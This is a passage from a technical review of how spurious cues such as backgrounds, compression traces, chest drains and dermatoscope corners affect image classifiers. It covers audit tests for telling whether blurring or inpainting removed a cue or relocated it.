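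Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. Filling the patches with a blurred copy of the picture reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Their blur was milder than its nominal σ of 10 pixels suggests. The filter was only 21 pixels wide, which cuts the bell curve off at one standard deviation on each side, so by direct calculation the actual standard deviation was about 5.6 pixels. People could still roughly tell what a fully blurred picture showed, so some of the reduction in bias may have come from content that the blur left behind.

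Training with random masks largely fixed the problem. Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches of each image blacked out at random, and it then kept its original predictions much longer as they removed patches. The pattern of random masks is unrelated to the label, so using it doesn't improve the network's predictions.

The fix doesn't carry over directly to background blurring, because an object mask isn't random. Training on blurred backgrounds makes the edit familiar, which removes the crossword effect, but the network could also learn whatever the outlines predict. Adding random blurred patches elsewhere in the image, including on the object, would make the outline harder to detect but would also remove some of the object's detail.

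Vision transformers can process an image with a region removed and not filled in. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for the missing patches, and the network mostly kept its answer or chose a related class. This avoids the strangeness of a fill, but the remaining tokens keep their positions, so a transformer trained on such images could still use the shape of the hole as a cue.

### Blurring only some of the pictures

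To save effort, an engineer might blur only the images that show the cue. For example, a hypothetical training set could have 1,000 waterbirds and 1,000 landbirds, with 95% of each on their usual background, as in the Waterbirds dataset. Then 950 waterbirds and 50 landbirds would be on water.

| Pictures that the engineer blurs | Blurred waterbirds | Blurred landbirds | Best accuracy from the blur alone |
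|---|---|---|---|
| Those that show water | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Those labelled "waterbird" | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| All, but the bird detector misses some | 800 | 980 | 59% |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

In the top row, blur predicts the label exactly as well as water did. This is true at any strength, even when the blur reduces the lake to a uniform grey, because the blur marks the same pictures that water did. It may also be easier for a network to detect. In use, the lakes behind waterbirds are sharp, so a classifier that relies on blur will label those birds as landbirds. Choosing which pictures to blur by their label is worse, because blur then predicts the label even where the background was misleading. In collections that blur only people's faces, the blur similarly marks every picture with a visible face.

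The third row shows the most likely accident. The engineer means to blur every background, but the detector that supplies the masks finds 98% of landbirds and only 80% of waterbirds, perhaps because gulls are often small and far away. Of the 220 pictures left sharp, 200 are waterbirds, so a sharp background is strong evidence for "waterbird" even though the overall accuracy is only 59%. Blurring those pictures entirely, birds included, would only replace this cue with another. Drawing the missing masks by hand solves the problem, and leaving another 180 landbirds sharp would at least equalise the share of sharp pictures in the two classes.

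### What resizing leaves behind

Even when an engineer edits every image the same way, the files may already have been processed differently. Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) had to deal with this in *Dissecting Image Crops*, when they trained networks to tell cropped photographs from whole ones. They cropped half of about 700,000 Flickr photographs to between 50% and 90% of their original width. One network received only a thumbnail of each picture, 224 by 149 pixels.

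A cropped photograph has fewer pixels than a whole one, so it needs less shrinking to become a thumbnail. The difference affects interpolation patterns of the kind Saleknia and Sabokrou studied, and networks can detect it even if the software picks its interpolation method at random. The network could have scored well by detecting the resizing factor, without learning anything about how cropping changes a scene.

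To prevent this, Van Hoorick and Vondrick resized every picture three times before making the thumbnail. Each time, they randomly chose a width between 1,024 and 2,048 pixels, a height within 20% of what would preserve the picture's proportions, and one of five interpolation methods. Each resizing overlays the pattern left by the one before, and after all three the original dimensions are very hard to recover.

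The control replaced each crop with the whole picture rescaled to the crop's size, which kept all the content and changed only the resolution. The thumbnail network's accuracy fell to 50%, or chance, compared with 79% on real crops. This is good evidence that the network had been using the content. The evidence would be even stronger if a network trained from scratch on the rescaled pictures also scored at chance, because with no other cue available, training would push that network to use even a faint trace of the rescaling.

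They also had to block shortcuts other than resolution. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so they shifted the small patches seen by another network by up to 8 pixels to hide their alignment with the blocks. Training accuracy rose unnaturally high when all the examples in a batch had the same label, and the effect disappeared once they mixed the labels. They suspect the cause was batch normalisation, which adjusts each example using statistics from the others in the batch. Filling whole batches with blurred pictures of one class could cause the same problem.

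They also found that a network can partly predict where in a photograph a patch came from, because lenses focus colours slightly differently away from the centre. The network chose the right one of 16 positions 21% of the time, compared with 15% without colour and 6% for guessing. Cropping a large photograph to the object may therefore leave a weak trace of the object's original position. Blurring the background doesn't remove this trace, because the colour fringes on the object stay sharp.

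Blurring backgrounds before resizing the images can create a new cue if image size differs between classes. If the waterbird photographs are 1,000 pixels wide and the landbird photographs 500, a blur of σ = 8 pixels followed by shrinking to 224 pixels gives an effective σ of about 1.8 pixels for waterbirds and 3.6 for landbirds. Background detail at 16 cycles per image then keeps 72% of its amplitude in the waterbird photographs but 27% in the landbird photographs, so the strength of the blur predicts the label. Resizing first avoids this, and drawing the blur strength at random from the same range for both classes would mask small differences that remain.

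### Detectors that learned the file's history

The clearest cases of a classifier learning such traces come from detectors of AI-generated images, but the problem is older than modern image generators. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of tampered photographs in which the forged and untouched pictures had different JPEG quality settings, a difference other researchers noticed in 2013.

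*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examines GenImage, a large benchmark whose real photographs are JPEG files from ImageNet and whose generated images are lossless PNG files. Compressing the generated images as JPEGs led detectors trained on GenImage to classify them as real. The detectors may have learned to associate JPEG compression with real photographs, or the compression may have destroyed artifacts left by the generator.

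Their next experiment separates the two. They tested a detector trained on pictures from the image generator Midjourney on uncompressed photographs of real faces, which contain no generator artifacts for compression to destroy. It classified 80.5% of them as real. After JPEG compression at quality 95, which is very light, the figure rose to 94.8%, and at quality 60 it was 100%. The detector was therefore using compression itself as evidence that a photograph was real. Compression wasn't its only evidence, since it classified four fifths of the uncompressed photographs correctly.

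Image size mattered too, because each generator produces pictures of a fixed size. Detectors made more mistakes on real photographs close in size to the generated pictures they had trained on. When Grommelt and colleagues removed both differences from the training data, accuracy on pictures from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points for two networks, and the detectors became more robust to compression.

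A losslessly saved image can still carry traces of earlier compression. *Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) examined generated-image detectors whose real training photographs came partly from LSUN, a collection that its makers had compressed with WEBP and then saved as lossless PNG files. The generated pictures had no WEBP traces. These detectors tended to mistake generated pictures for real ones after WEBP compression, and leaving the LSUN photographs out of training reduced the problem.

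Those detectors had trained with random blurring and random JPEG compression, but learned the WEBP trace anyway. Random degradation seems to protect against the kind of trace it imitates, but not necessarily against a related one. A random crop-and-resize step was meant to make one detector insensitive to resizing, but it had the opposite effect. The real photographs were usually larger than the generated ones, so the step shrank them more, and the detector learned to associate shrinking with real photographs. Applying the same edit to every image is therefore not enough if the images differ beforehand.

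Rajan and Lee also propose a repair that needs no knowledge of the trace. They retrained only the final layer of their detectors, where a negative weight makes a feature count as evidence for "real", and set every negative weight to zero. Features could then count only as evidence for "generated". Average precision, which is 100 when a detector scores every generated picture above every real one, rose from 57.3 to 99.3 for one detector and from 80.6 to 90.5 for another on pictures from FLUX, a newer generator than the one used in training. These pictures had not been compressed or resized, so the gains show that the detectors had also learned misleading signs of reality unrelated to file history.

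The repaired detectors resisted WEBP compression and shrinking better than the originals. Enlarging a real photograph still made them rate it as more likely to be generated, because the method leaves spurious signs of "generated" in place. A detector trained without the LSUN photographs withstood WEBP compression better than the repaired one. Rajan and Lee suggest that earlier layers had learned to combine the generator's artifacts with the absence of WEBP traces, just as the network in Hesse and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment used the absence of a patch. If an engineer knows which files differ, correcting the data seems safer than correcting the classifier.

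Guillaro and colleagues matched real and generated pictures in content as well as format by making each generated picture from a real one. They trained the same network on several versions of the data, all with random blurring and JPEG compression, and tested it on ten sets of pictures from newer generators and social media.

| Source of the generated training pictures | Average accuracy | Area under the curve |
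|---|---|---|
| Text descriptions of the real pictures | 61.9% | 93.5% |
| Real pictures passed through the generator | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| The same, plus versions with regenerated parts | 96.4% | 99.3% |

Accuracy here gives real and generated pictures equal weight and uses a fixed threshold, while the area under the curve measures how well the detector ranks them across all thresholds. The first detector already ranked pictures fairly well, so much of its poor accuracy came from where its scores fell relative to the threshold. The changes altered content and variety as well as file history, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

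Matched test data can show whether a classifier relies on traces of the edit, even when the training data can't be corrected. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports its results separately for compressed and uncompressed real photographs. It found that some existing detectors behaved inconsistently across the two, while its own method, which models real images with a lossless encoder, did not depend on the difference. An engineer could test a blurred bird collection the same way, by giving both kinds of bird the same compression, size and blur and checking whether accuracy drops.

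## Which tests tell removal from relocation?

Showing that a cue was removed requires evidence about both the image and the classifier, so no single measurement is enough. Six tests help an engineer who has blurred the backgrounds tell whether the cue was removed, survived, or was relocated. The early tests are fairly easy to run, while the later ones need repeated training or new photographs.

### Test 1: Train an audit classifier on the edited region

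The engineer trains a new network to tell water from land using only the blurred backgrounds, without the birds, and measures its accuracy on backgrounds it hasn't seen. This is easy for Waterbirds, because the backgrounds exist as separate pictures before the birds are pasted on. In ordinary photographs, cutting out the bird leaves a hole, and the network could use its outline to guess the kind of bird, and from that the background. Cropping rectangles of background that don't touch the bird avoids this. Half of the backgrounds should show water, so that guessing scores 50%.

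Accuracy clearly above 50% proves that the attribute has survived. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts an accuracy a into a minimum amount of information:

I(A; T(X)) ≥ 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

Telling water from land takes one bit of information. If the audit classifier is right 95% of the time, the backgrounds hold at least 0.71 of that bit, and if it is right 80% of the time, they hold at least 0.28. These figures are lower bounds, so a stronger network might extract more.

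An accuracy near 50% is therefore little evidence of removal if the audit classifier is weak. The network may be too small, or it may have been trained on too few images or for too short a time. The test set can also be too small to reveal a faint trace of the cue. A score of 52% is only about 1.3 standard errors above guessing on 1,000 backgrounds, but 4 on 10,000.

One way to check the audit is to add a trace of known strength, such as a faint brightness gradient, to a random half of the blurred backgrounds and train the same network to identify that half. If it can't, its failure to tell water from land is weak evidence that blurring removed the cue. The audit classifier should also be at least as capable as the bird classifier, which could otherwise use a trace that the audit missed.

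### Reading a cue is different from using it

Even if an audit classifier can recognise the background, that doesn't prove the bird classifier uses it. For example, a bird classifier trained on images with swapped backgrounds can largely ignore lakes that any audit classifier would recognise.

Researchers also train audit classifiers, called probes, on a network's internal features instead of on pictures. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that a probe can go wrong even under ideal conditions. They studied text models, where the main task might be to judge a tweet's sentiment and the unwanted concept its author's gender. They assumed that the features split cleanly into concept features and main-task features, and that the concept features alone could classify every example correctly. Their probe is a linear classifier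 that maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples.

They proved that such a probe still puts weight on the main-task features if those features point to the correct label for the examples nearest the boundary. This widens the margin but doesn't improve accuracy.

In an invented example, w measures how watery the background looks and b measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird. There are two kinds of water picture, a waterbird on faint water (w = 1, b = 1) and a landbird on vivid water (w = 3, b = −1). The land pictures have the same values with the signs reversed. The sign of w alone identifies every background, with a margin of 1. The sum w + b equals 2 for both kinds of water picture, which gives a margin of 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 with the weights scaled to unit length. A probe that maximises its margin therefore gives the bird as much weight as the background.

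An audit classifier trained on whole edited pictures could make the same mistake and predict "water" partly from the bird. Its accuracy would then overstate how much of the water cue remains in the blurred lake. Training it on the background alone prevents this, and pairing birds with backgrounds at random makes it less likely.

The same mistake undermines methods that use a probe to remove a concept, such as one that repeatedly deletes the direction the probe finds. In the bird example, deleting w + b leaves only w − b, a mixture of background and bird. A classifier that had used only the bird would then have to use the background too. Kumar and colleagues proved that enough repetitions can destroy all the information in the features. In their experiments, a classifier that had not used the concept either began to use it after the deletion or became less accurate. A loss of accuracy after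 such a deletion is therefore poor evidence that the original classifier relied on the concept.

Another method trains the features so that a probe cannot predict the concept from them. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the probe performs at chance while the main classifier still uses the concept, because using it widens the classifier's margin. Their proofs concern fixed features and could apply to image networks, but they ran their experiments on text and synthetic data.

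Wang and Lu report a similar mismatch in image networks. They applied LEACE, a method that removes the information a linear probe could use to predict an attribute, to classifiers trained on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50.9%, which is close to guessing. But the classifiers' predictions for an image and for a copy without the cue still differed, on average, by 28% of the original distance. Wang and Lu's own method left probe accuracy slightly higher, at 53.7%, but reduced the remaining distance to 16%. A stronger, nonlinear probe might have found the cue after LEACE, so the result also shows the risk of relying on a weak probe.

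### Test 2: Swap the edited backgrounds

To measure reliance on the blurred background, the engineer keeps each test bird in place, replaces the blurred lake behind it with a blurred forest, and records how much the classifier's scores or probabilities change. As a control, the engineer also replaces the lake with a different blurred lake. If that changes the output almost as much, the classifier is reacting to the swap or to details of the scene rather than to the difference between water and land.

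A classifier that barely responds to blurred lakes may still respond to sharp ones. If it will be used on images with sharp backgrounds, the engineer should repeat the test on such images.

The choice of replacement for a cue affects the test result. In a small experiment for the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) put silhouettes of handwritten digits on tiny photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds in training. With four backgrounds per digit, a small network scored 37.5% when familiar backgrounds were shuffled among the digits and 45.7% on backgrounds it had never seen. Shuffling can pair a digit with a background the network associates with a different digit, while a new background carries no learned association. But the network could fail on a new background either because the cue is missing or because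 the input is unfamiliar.

Hidayat also counted how often the network answered with the digit that the background had been paired with in training. With eight backgrounds per digit, this happened in 26.9% of cases. The count misses subtler effects of the background, such as making the network less certain of the right digit.

A swap test can show that a classifier relies less on the background, but not whether it now relies on the bird or on another cue.

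### Test 3: Retrain and flip each candidate cue

Testing for relocation requires two classifiers with the same starting weights and settings, one trained on the original pictures and one on the blurred pictures. The engineer lists the cues that either classifier might use, such as the background, a boat, or the bird's size and position. For each cue, the engineer makes pairs of test pictures that differ only in that cue and compares its effect on the two classifiers. If blurring relocated the cue, the background would affect the classifier trained on blurred pictures less than the other classifier, and another cue would affect it more.

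Flipping a cue without changing anything else is easiest in composite datasets such as UrbanCars, where Alavi swapped cues and found no shift in reliance between the two planted ones. In ordinary photographs, removing a boat may also alter the water around it, and researchers can flip only the cues they have identified.

Another cue's effect can rise without the classifier having learned to rely on it more. Wang and Lu corrected the background's influence inside a fixed UrbanCars classifier, and the remaining influence of the second object rose slightly, from 1.00 to 1.05 on their scale. Correcting the object's influence raised the background's to 1.04. The classifier's weights didn't change, so training can't have shifted its reliance from one cue to the other.

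To separate the effect of blurring from the effect of retraining, the engineer can run the original classifier on the blurred pictures and flip the other cues there. If flipping them changes its predictions more than it did on the unblurred pictures, that increase comes from the change in the pictures. A further increase in the retrained classifier suggests that it has learned to rely more on the other cues.

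### A worked example

Suppose an engineer applies these tests to a set of bird images in which boats also tend to appear with waterbirds. The figures are invented. A cue's "effect" is the average drop, in percentage points, in the probability the classifier assigns to the correct kind of bird when the cue changes from matching the bird to conflicting with it.

| Measurement | Before blurring | After blurring | If the cue had been removed |
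|---|---|---|---|
| Audit accuracy | 95% | 80% | About 50% |
| Effect of swapping the background | 30 points | 10 points | About 0 |
| Effect of flipping the boat | 5 points | 22 points | About 5 points or less |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 60% | Probably higher |

The audit accuracy of 80% shows that the attribute has survived. If 95% of training backgrounds agree with the bird, the earlier formula gives a background-only rule 77% accuracy on the training pictures. Training therefore still rewards the classifier for using the background, and the remaining effect of 10 points shows that the classifier still uses it.

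The fall from 30 points to 10 overstates the benefit of blurring, because the effect of the boat rose by 17 points. If the effects roughly add up, the two cues together lowered accuracy by 35 points before blurring and 32 afterwards, so blurring hardly helps on images where both cues mislead. This could explain why worst-group accuracy stayed flat even though the classifier had changed a good deal.

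The engineer should also run the original classifier on the blurred pictures. If the boat's effect there is about 5 points, the new classifier has learned to rely more on boats, and the result is survival with relocation. If it is already 22, the blur has exposed a reliance that existed before. The engineer also needs several training runs. If the boat's effect typically varies by 6 points between runs, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so a rise of 17 points would be convincing but a rise of 5 wouldn't be.

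Other results after blurring would lead to different conclusions.

| Audit accuracy | Background effect | Boat effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | Removal, if the audit classifier is strong and the list of cues is complete |
| 80% | 0 | 5 | Survival, but the classifier doesn't use the cue |
| 50% | 0 | 22 | The attribute is gone from the background, but reliance has moved to boats |
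| 50% | 10 | 5 | The audit missed a trace, or the swap changed something besides water and land |

The result in the second row would be good enough for many purposes, but it doesn't meet the definition of removal. Later retraining could lead the classifier to use the surviving cue again.

### Test 4: Repeat the edit with masks from other images

A sharp bird on a blurred background has a visible outline, and the outline can predict the label. To test whether the classifier uses the outline, the engineer blurs each test picture using a mask from another picture, so that the sharp area no longer fits the bird. One set of masks comes from birds of the same type and another, matched in area, from birds of the opposite type.

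Both sets of swapped masks blur parts of the bird and leave patches of the scene sharp, so both should lower accuracy. The useful figure is the difference in accuracy between the two sets. Suppose accuracy is 90% with the right masks, 78% with masks from the same type of bird and 70% with masks from the opposite type. The misplaced blur would account for the first 12 points lost, and the link between outline and label for the other 8.

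If a classifier also improves as much when trained with randomly borrowed masks as with the right ones, the benefit probably came from blurring in general, not from weakening the background. Neither this comparison nor the earlier one with borrowed masks detects traces unrelated to the mask's shape, such as a stronger blur in one class. They also can't show whether the outline is a true feature of the bird or an accident of how someone drew the mask.

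### Test 5: Vary the strength of the blur

A single blur strength can mislead, so the engineer repeats the audit and the retraining at several strengths, such as σ = 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. Doubling is a natural step because the fraction of a wave that survives a Gaussian blur depends only on σ times the wave's frequency, so each doubling halves the frequency at which the blur has a given effect.

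The last step replaces every background with the same flat grey. An audit classifier that sees only the grey region must score 50%, apart from chance variation. A higher score would point to a fault in the procedure, such as saving some files differently from others.

If the boat's effect rises over the same range of strengths in which the background's effect falls, that is stronger evidence of relocation than a single comparison. If the audit's accuracy falls at first and then stays at 70% however strong the blur, the remaining carrier is probably the mean colour. The audit's accuracy could also rise at some strengths, as in the earlier brightness example.

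The sweep takes a lot of compute because it requires training 30 classifiers, five for each of the six versions. A stronger blur also weakens the background and makes its contrast with the sharp bird more obvious at the same time, so a rise in reliance on the outline caused by the contrast could look like a response to the weaker background. Repeating Test 4 at each blur strength would help separate the two effects.

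### Test 6: Use data from another source

The first five tests can check only the cues and traces the engineer has thought of. Photographs from another source can reveal others, because different photographers, places and cameras may break links that nobody noticed in the original collection. The engineer tests both classifiers on these photographs and compares their losses. If blurring helped on the original test set but not on these photographs, the new classifier may rely on a cue found only in the original collection.

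The size of one classifier's loss is hard to interpret without a comparison. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Feature salience* with photographs of cats and dogs. They put a faint watermark on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve for each test set.

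| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Half of each | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The network that had learned to link watermarks with dogs lost 13 points when the link disappeared. The network trained with balanced watermarks lost almost nothing under the same change, so harder test pictures don't explain the drop. But the network that had never seen a watermark also lost 5 points when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs. It couldn't have learned to use them, so unfamiliar input alone can cause a noticeable loss.

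Data from another source can also have the same spurious correlation as the original data. If birdwatchers everywhere photograph seabirds from far away, a classifier that uses the bird's size in the image may do well on every collection. And when accuracy falls, the test doesn't show which cue caused the drop.

### What heat maps can add

A heat map colours each pixel by the score that an attribution method gives it, and engineers often use these maps to check whether a classifier uses the background. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to their cat-and-dog networks. All five highlighted the watermark strongly whether or not the network had learned to use it, and even when none of the training images had contained one.

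Whether the test picture contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much heat the heatmaps placed on the watermarked area, while the role of watermarks in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge detector that has no access to the network.

Blurring removes edges, so a heatmap's signal over a lake could fade even if the classifier relied on the lake's colour as much as before. A map that shifts from the lake to the bird might therefore look like successful removal when the blur had only made the edges less visible.

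Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of the scores, averaged over the colour channels, and tested only five of the many methods, so their result may not cover every kind of heat map. Heat maps can still suggest candidates for Test 3. For example, a bright spot over a tag in the corner is a good reason to remove the tag and measure the effect. But the classifier may still use a region that is dark on the map.

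### Following a cue through a fixed classifier

Most of these tests compare inputs and outputs. Wang and Lu instead followed a cue through the layers of a classifier with fixed weights. One layer at a time, they replaced the internal states at the cue's location with those from a second run on a cue-free copy of the image. For background cues, the copy had the same bird or car in front of a different background.

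They measured two quantities at each layer. Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that lies within the cue's original location:

L = difference inside the cue's location / difference everywhere.

Withdrawability measures how much of the cue's effect on the output the replacement undoes:

W = (z(x) − z(replaced)) / (z(x) − z(x without the cue)).

Suppose the "waterbird" score is 6 with the lake and 4 without it. If replacing the states at an early layer gives 4.2 and the same replacement at a late layer gives 5.8, W is 0.9 at the early layer and 0.1 at the late one. Wang and Lu call it "lock-in" when W stays at or below 0.2 for three consecutive measured layers.

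Lock-in occurred in 86 to 93% of cases on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and typically began 57 to 66% of the way through the network. In cases with both lock-in and a decline in locality, locality declined first 80 to 89% of the time, so the cue's influence had begun to spread while replacing the original location could still undo much of it. These rates cover only cases in which the cue changed the score by at least 0.5, about half of the otherwise acceptable cases.

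Part of this pattern follows from the design. W equals 1 at the input by construction, so the study doesn't show that editing pixels fails. W also has to reach 0 after the last layer, because a standard vision transformer computes its prediction from the class token, which Wang and Lu never replaced. Their finding is about where control is lost between the input and the end of the last layer. They didn't blur backgrounds or train a new classifier on edited pictures, so they didn't test whether training relocates the cue.

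Their controls make it less likely that the pattern comes from editing in general. Swapping a background for another of the same type didn't reproduce it, and neither did replacing random regions as large as the cue. The random regions provide little evidence about backgrounds, though, because a background that fills more than half the picture leaves no room for an equally large region elsewhere. Widening the replaced area delayed lock-in but didn't eliminate it. When Wang and Lu used two replacement backgrounds for the same pictures, the order in which cases locked in was similar (rank correlation 0.79).

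Some of the paper's figures don't fit its own definitions. The remaining distance from the cue-free prediction should be about 1 for an untouched classifier and 0 when the classifier receives the cue-free copy, but the main comparison gives 0.89 to 0.92 for the untouched classifier and 0.36 to 0.41 for removing the cue at the input. The exact distances, including those for LEACE, should therefore be treated with caution. The evidence for the general pattern of lock-in comes from a separate measure.

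### Shortcuts spread across layers

Wang and Lu's results concern a cue passing through a trained network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, asked which layers are responsible when a network learns a shortcut. They divided each network into six blocks and trained two versions side by side, one on clean images and the other on images with a spurious cue. The second version shared some blocks with the first, so only its remaining blocks learned from the skewed data. They also ran the reverse experiment, in which some blocks came from a network trained on the skewed images and the rest learned from clean ones.

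An invented example shows how Tsoy and Konstantinov attributed errors to the early blocks. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of clean test pictures after clean training and 25% after skewed training. If training the early blocks on clean pictures and the rest on skewed ones gives 17% error, the early blocks account for 25 − 17 = 8 points by encoding the spurious feature. If keeping the early blocks from the skewed network and training the later blocks on clean pictures gives 11%, the early blocks account for 11 − 5 = 6 points by losing features of the object that the later blocks need, which they call forgetting.

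The experiments tested four architectures on small pictures with digits as watermarks, on Waterbirds, and on faces in which gender correlated with hair colour. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Shallow layers contributed most to encoding spurious features, while deep layers contributed most to forgetting useful ones. The contributions of individual blocks generally didn't add up to the total, so interactions between blocks also mattered. How the contributions were spread across blocks varied a lot between datasets and architectures.

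Given these results, an engineer who runs Test 3 to find out what blurring does to training should retrain every layer, starting from weights that the original bird pictures haven't shaped. Retraining only the last layer on blurred backgrounds would leave the early layers' encoding of water in place, along with any loss of bird features in the layers between. The classifier might then rely on boats because the frozen layers provide too little detail about the bird, even if a fully retrained network would have used the bird.

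## What happens to known spurious cues in medical images?

Few medical collections have separate layers like those of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, so researchers can rarely switch one cue without changing the rest of the picture. They use weaker tests, such as sorting test images by whether they contain a cue, filling the cue in, or hiding whole regions. None of the studies below blurs only the region that carries a cue, retrains the classifier and then checks which cues it relies on. The studies cover cues that range in size from a thin tube to the amount of tissue in a picture, and a cue's size largely determines what a blur would do to it.

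### Chest drains, text and pen marks

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by putting a tube called a chest drain through the chest wall. The drain appears on later X-rays, so it correlates with the label "pneumothorax" without being a sign of the disease. A classifier that relies on drains does best on patients who are already diagnosed.

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard network, on up to 24,000 images from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They tested it on 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without, varying how many of the pneumothorax images contained a drain. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), where guessing gives 0.5.

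The AUC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax image contained a drain and 0.77 when none did. On images from another collection, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images only narrowed the gap on CheXpert from 10 points to 8.

The images with and without drains show different patients, so part of the gap could reflect how easy the collapsed lungs were to see. Comparing scores for the same image before and after erasing the drain would be a cleaner test. Even so, the results are fairly good evidence of reliance on drains. The images were resized to 512 by 512 pixels, so drains apparently remain detectable at that resolution.

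Stronger blurring of the whole X-ray would destroy the evidence of a collapsed lung before it destroyed the cue, the chest drain. A drain is typically 5 to 10 mm across and a chest X-ray covers about 40 cm, so the drain is roughly 3 to 6 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. A blur of σ = 8 pixels would leave between 14% and 27% of the drain's contrast, which the ribs and blood vessels might hide. But the edge of a collapsed lung often appears as an even thinner line, which the same blur would weaken more.

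Text and pen marks have been studied less. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues mention preliminary results in which a mammogram classifier did worse without the text that names the view. They also describe an experiment in which Winkler and colleagues added pen marks to pictures of skin lesions and found that this could flip a network's answer. Adding a mark leaves the lesion unchanged, so this is better evidence that the network relies on the marks than a comparison of different patients would be, but it doesn't show what blurring the mark would do.

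### Filling in small cues

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, trained a "lens" to find small cues and paint over them. The lens consists of two networks placed in front of the classifier. One produces a map A of where to edit, and the other produces replacement pixels R. The edited image is

I′ = A·R + (1 − A)·I,

where I is the original. The lens learns whichever edits most increase the classifier's error, but it incurs a penalty if it changes more than a set share of the image. With a small enough allowance, it can erase a logo but not a bird.

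Müller and colleagues trained classifiers on images with planted cues and tested them on images without the cues. One task was to sort images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and a harder one was to tell geese from pelicans in greyscale photographs.

| Cue in the training images | Accuracy without lens | Accuracy with lens |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no cue | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose colour gives the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
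| CIFAR-10, dot whose position gives the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans, no cue | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Geese and pelicans, logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans, watermark across the image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens recovered 80% to 90% of the lost accuracy for the dots and the logo, although the logo result is uncertain by 9 points either way. It recovered only about a third for the watermark. In a separate run with the position dots, the best allowance was about 2.5% of the image, roughly the area of a dot, so the method works best when someone can guess the size of the cue.

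High accuracy on clean images shows that the classifier learned to recognise the objects, but it may still use the dots when they are present. To keep training stable, Müller and colleagues also trained it on the original images, dots included, which continued to reward it for using them. Testing whether it still follows a dot of the wrong colour would show whether they had removed the reliance or only added a second way to get the answer.

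They also applied the lens to chest X-rays labelled healthy, COVID-19 or pneumonia, many of which have text and markers in the corners. The lens painted over the markers, and heat maps of the classifier's response moved from the corners to the lungs. The cat-and-dog experiments showed that heat maps are weak evidence of what a classifier uses, so this shift doesn't prove that the classifier stopped using the markers. This collection has no version without the cues, so they couldn't measure the effect on accuracy. The classifier could also have switched to a broader difference between sources, such as exposure, which the lens cannot edit, and they didn't test for this.

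Filling in a cue can also cause errors in an existing classifier that uses the cue's absence to make predictions, as with the coloured skin patches. For example, a pneumothorax classifier might label an image as healthy because the drain has been painted over.

### Dark corners on skin images

Doctors photograph skin lesions through a dermatoscope, a magnifier whose round lens can leave the corners of the picture black. In the public images that Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) used, dark corners were more common in pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, than in pictures of other lesions, so a classifier can use them as a spurious cue for melanoma.

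Pewton and colleagues trained and validated a network on 6,126 images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images with them. Half the images in each set were melanomas. The network's accuracy was 82% on the validation images and 57% on the test images. When the corners were large, it classified nearly every image as melanoma, correctly identifying 99% of the melanomas but only 1% of the other lesions.

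This network was trained on images without dark corners, so it couldn't have learned from them that dark corners go with melanoma. The corners probably affected its predictions because melanomas are often dark brown or black. Leaving a cue out of the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will ignore it.

One repair left the network unchanged and filled in the dark corners of the test images with standard algorithms that continue the surrounding colours outwards. The other retrained the network on images with artificial dark corners that had either hard or soft edges. The published rates imply what share of images each network labelled "melanoma". The correct share is always 50%.

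| Training images | Test images | Corners under 1% of image | Small corners | Medium corners | Large corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corners | Unedited | 82% | 77% | 84% | 99% |
| No corners | Corners filled in | 80% | 78% | 79% | 61% |
| Hard-edged corners | Unedited | 74% | 79% | 82% | 92% |
| Soft-edged corners | Unedited | 73% | 75% | 61% | 30% |

Filling in large corners weakened their influence considerably, and accuracy on the images that had them rose from 51% to about 61%. The filling made little difference to the other images.

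After retraining, the network gave far fewer melanoma answers for images with large corners (bottom row), which suggests it had not learned to ignore the corners, although Pewton and colleagues conclude that it had. It caught only 39% of the melanomas in those images, a serious failure for a cancer test. Filling in the large corners with one of the two algorithms raised this network's share of melanoma answers from 30% to 51%. The network was still using the corners, but now as evidence against melanoma, so retraining had neither removed its reliance on them nor moved it to another carrier.

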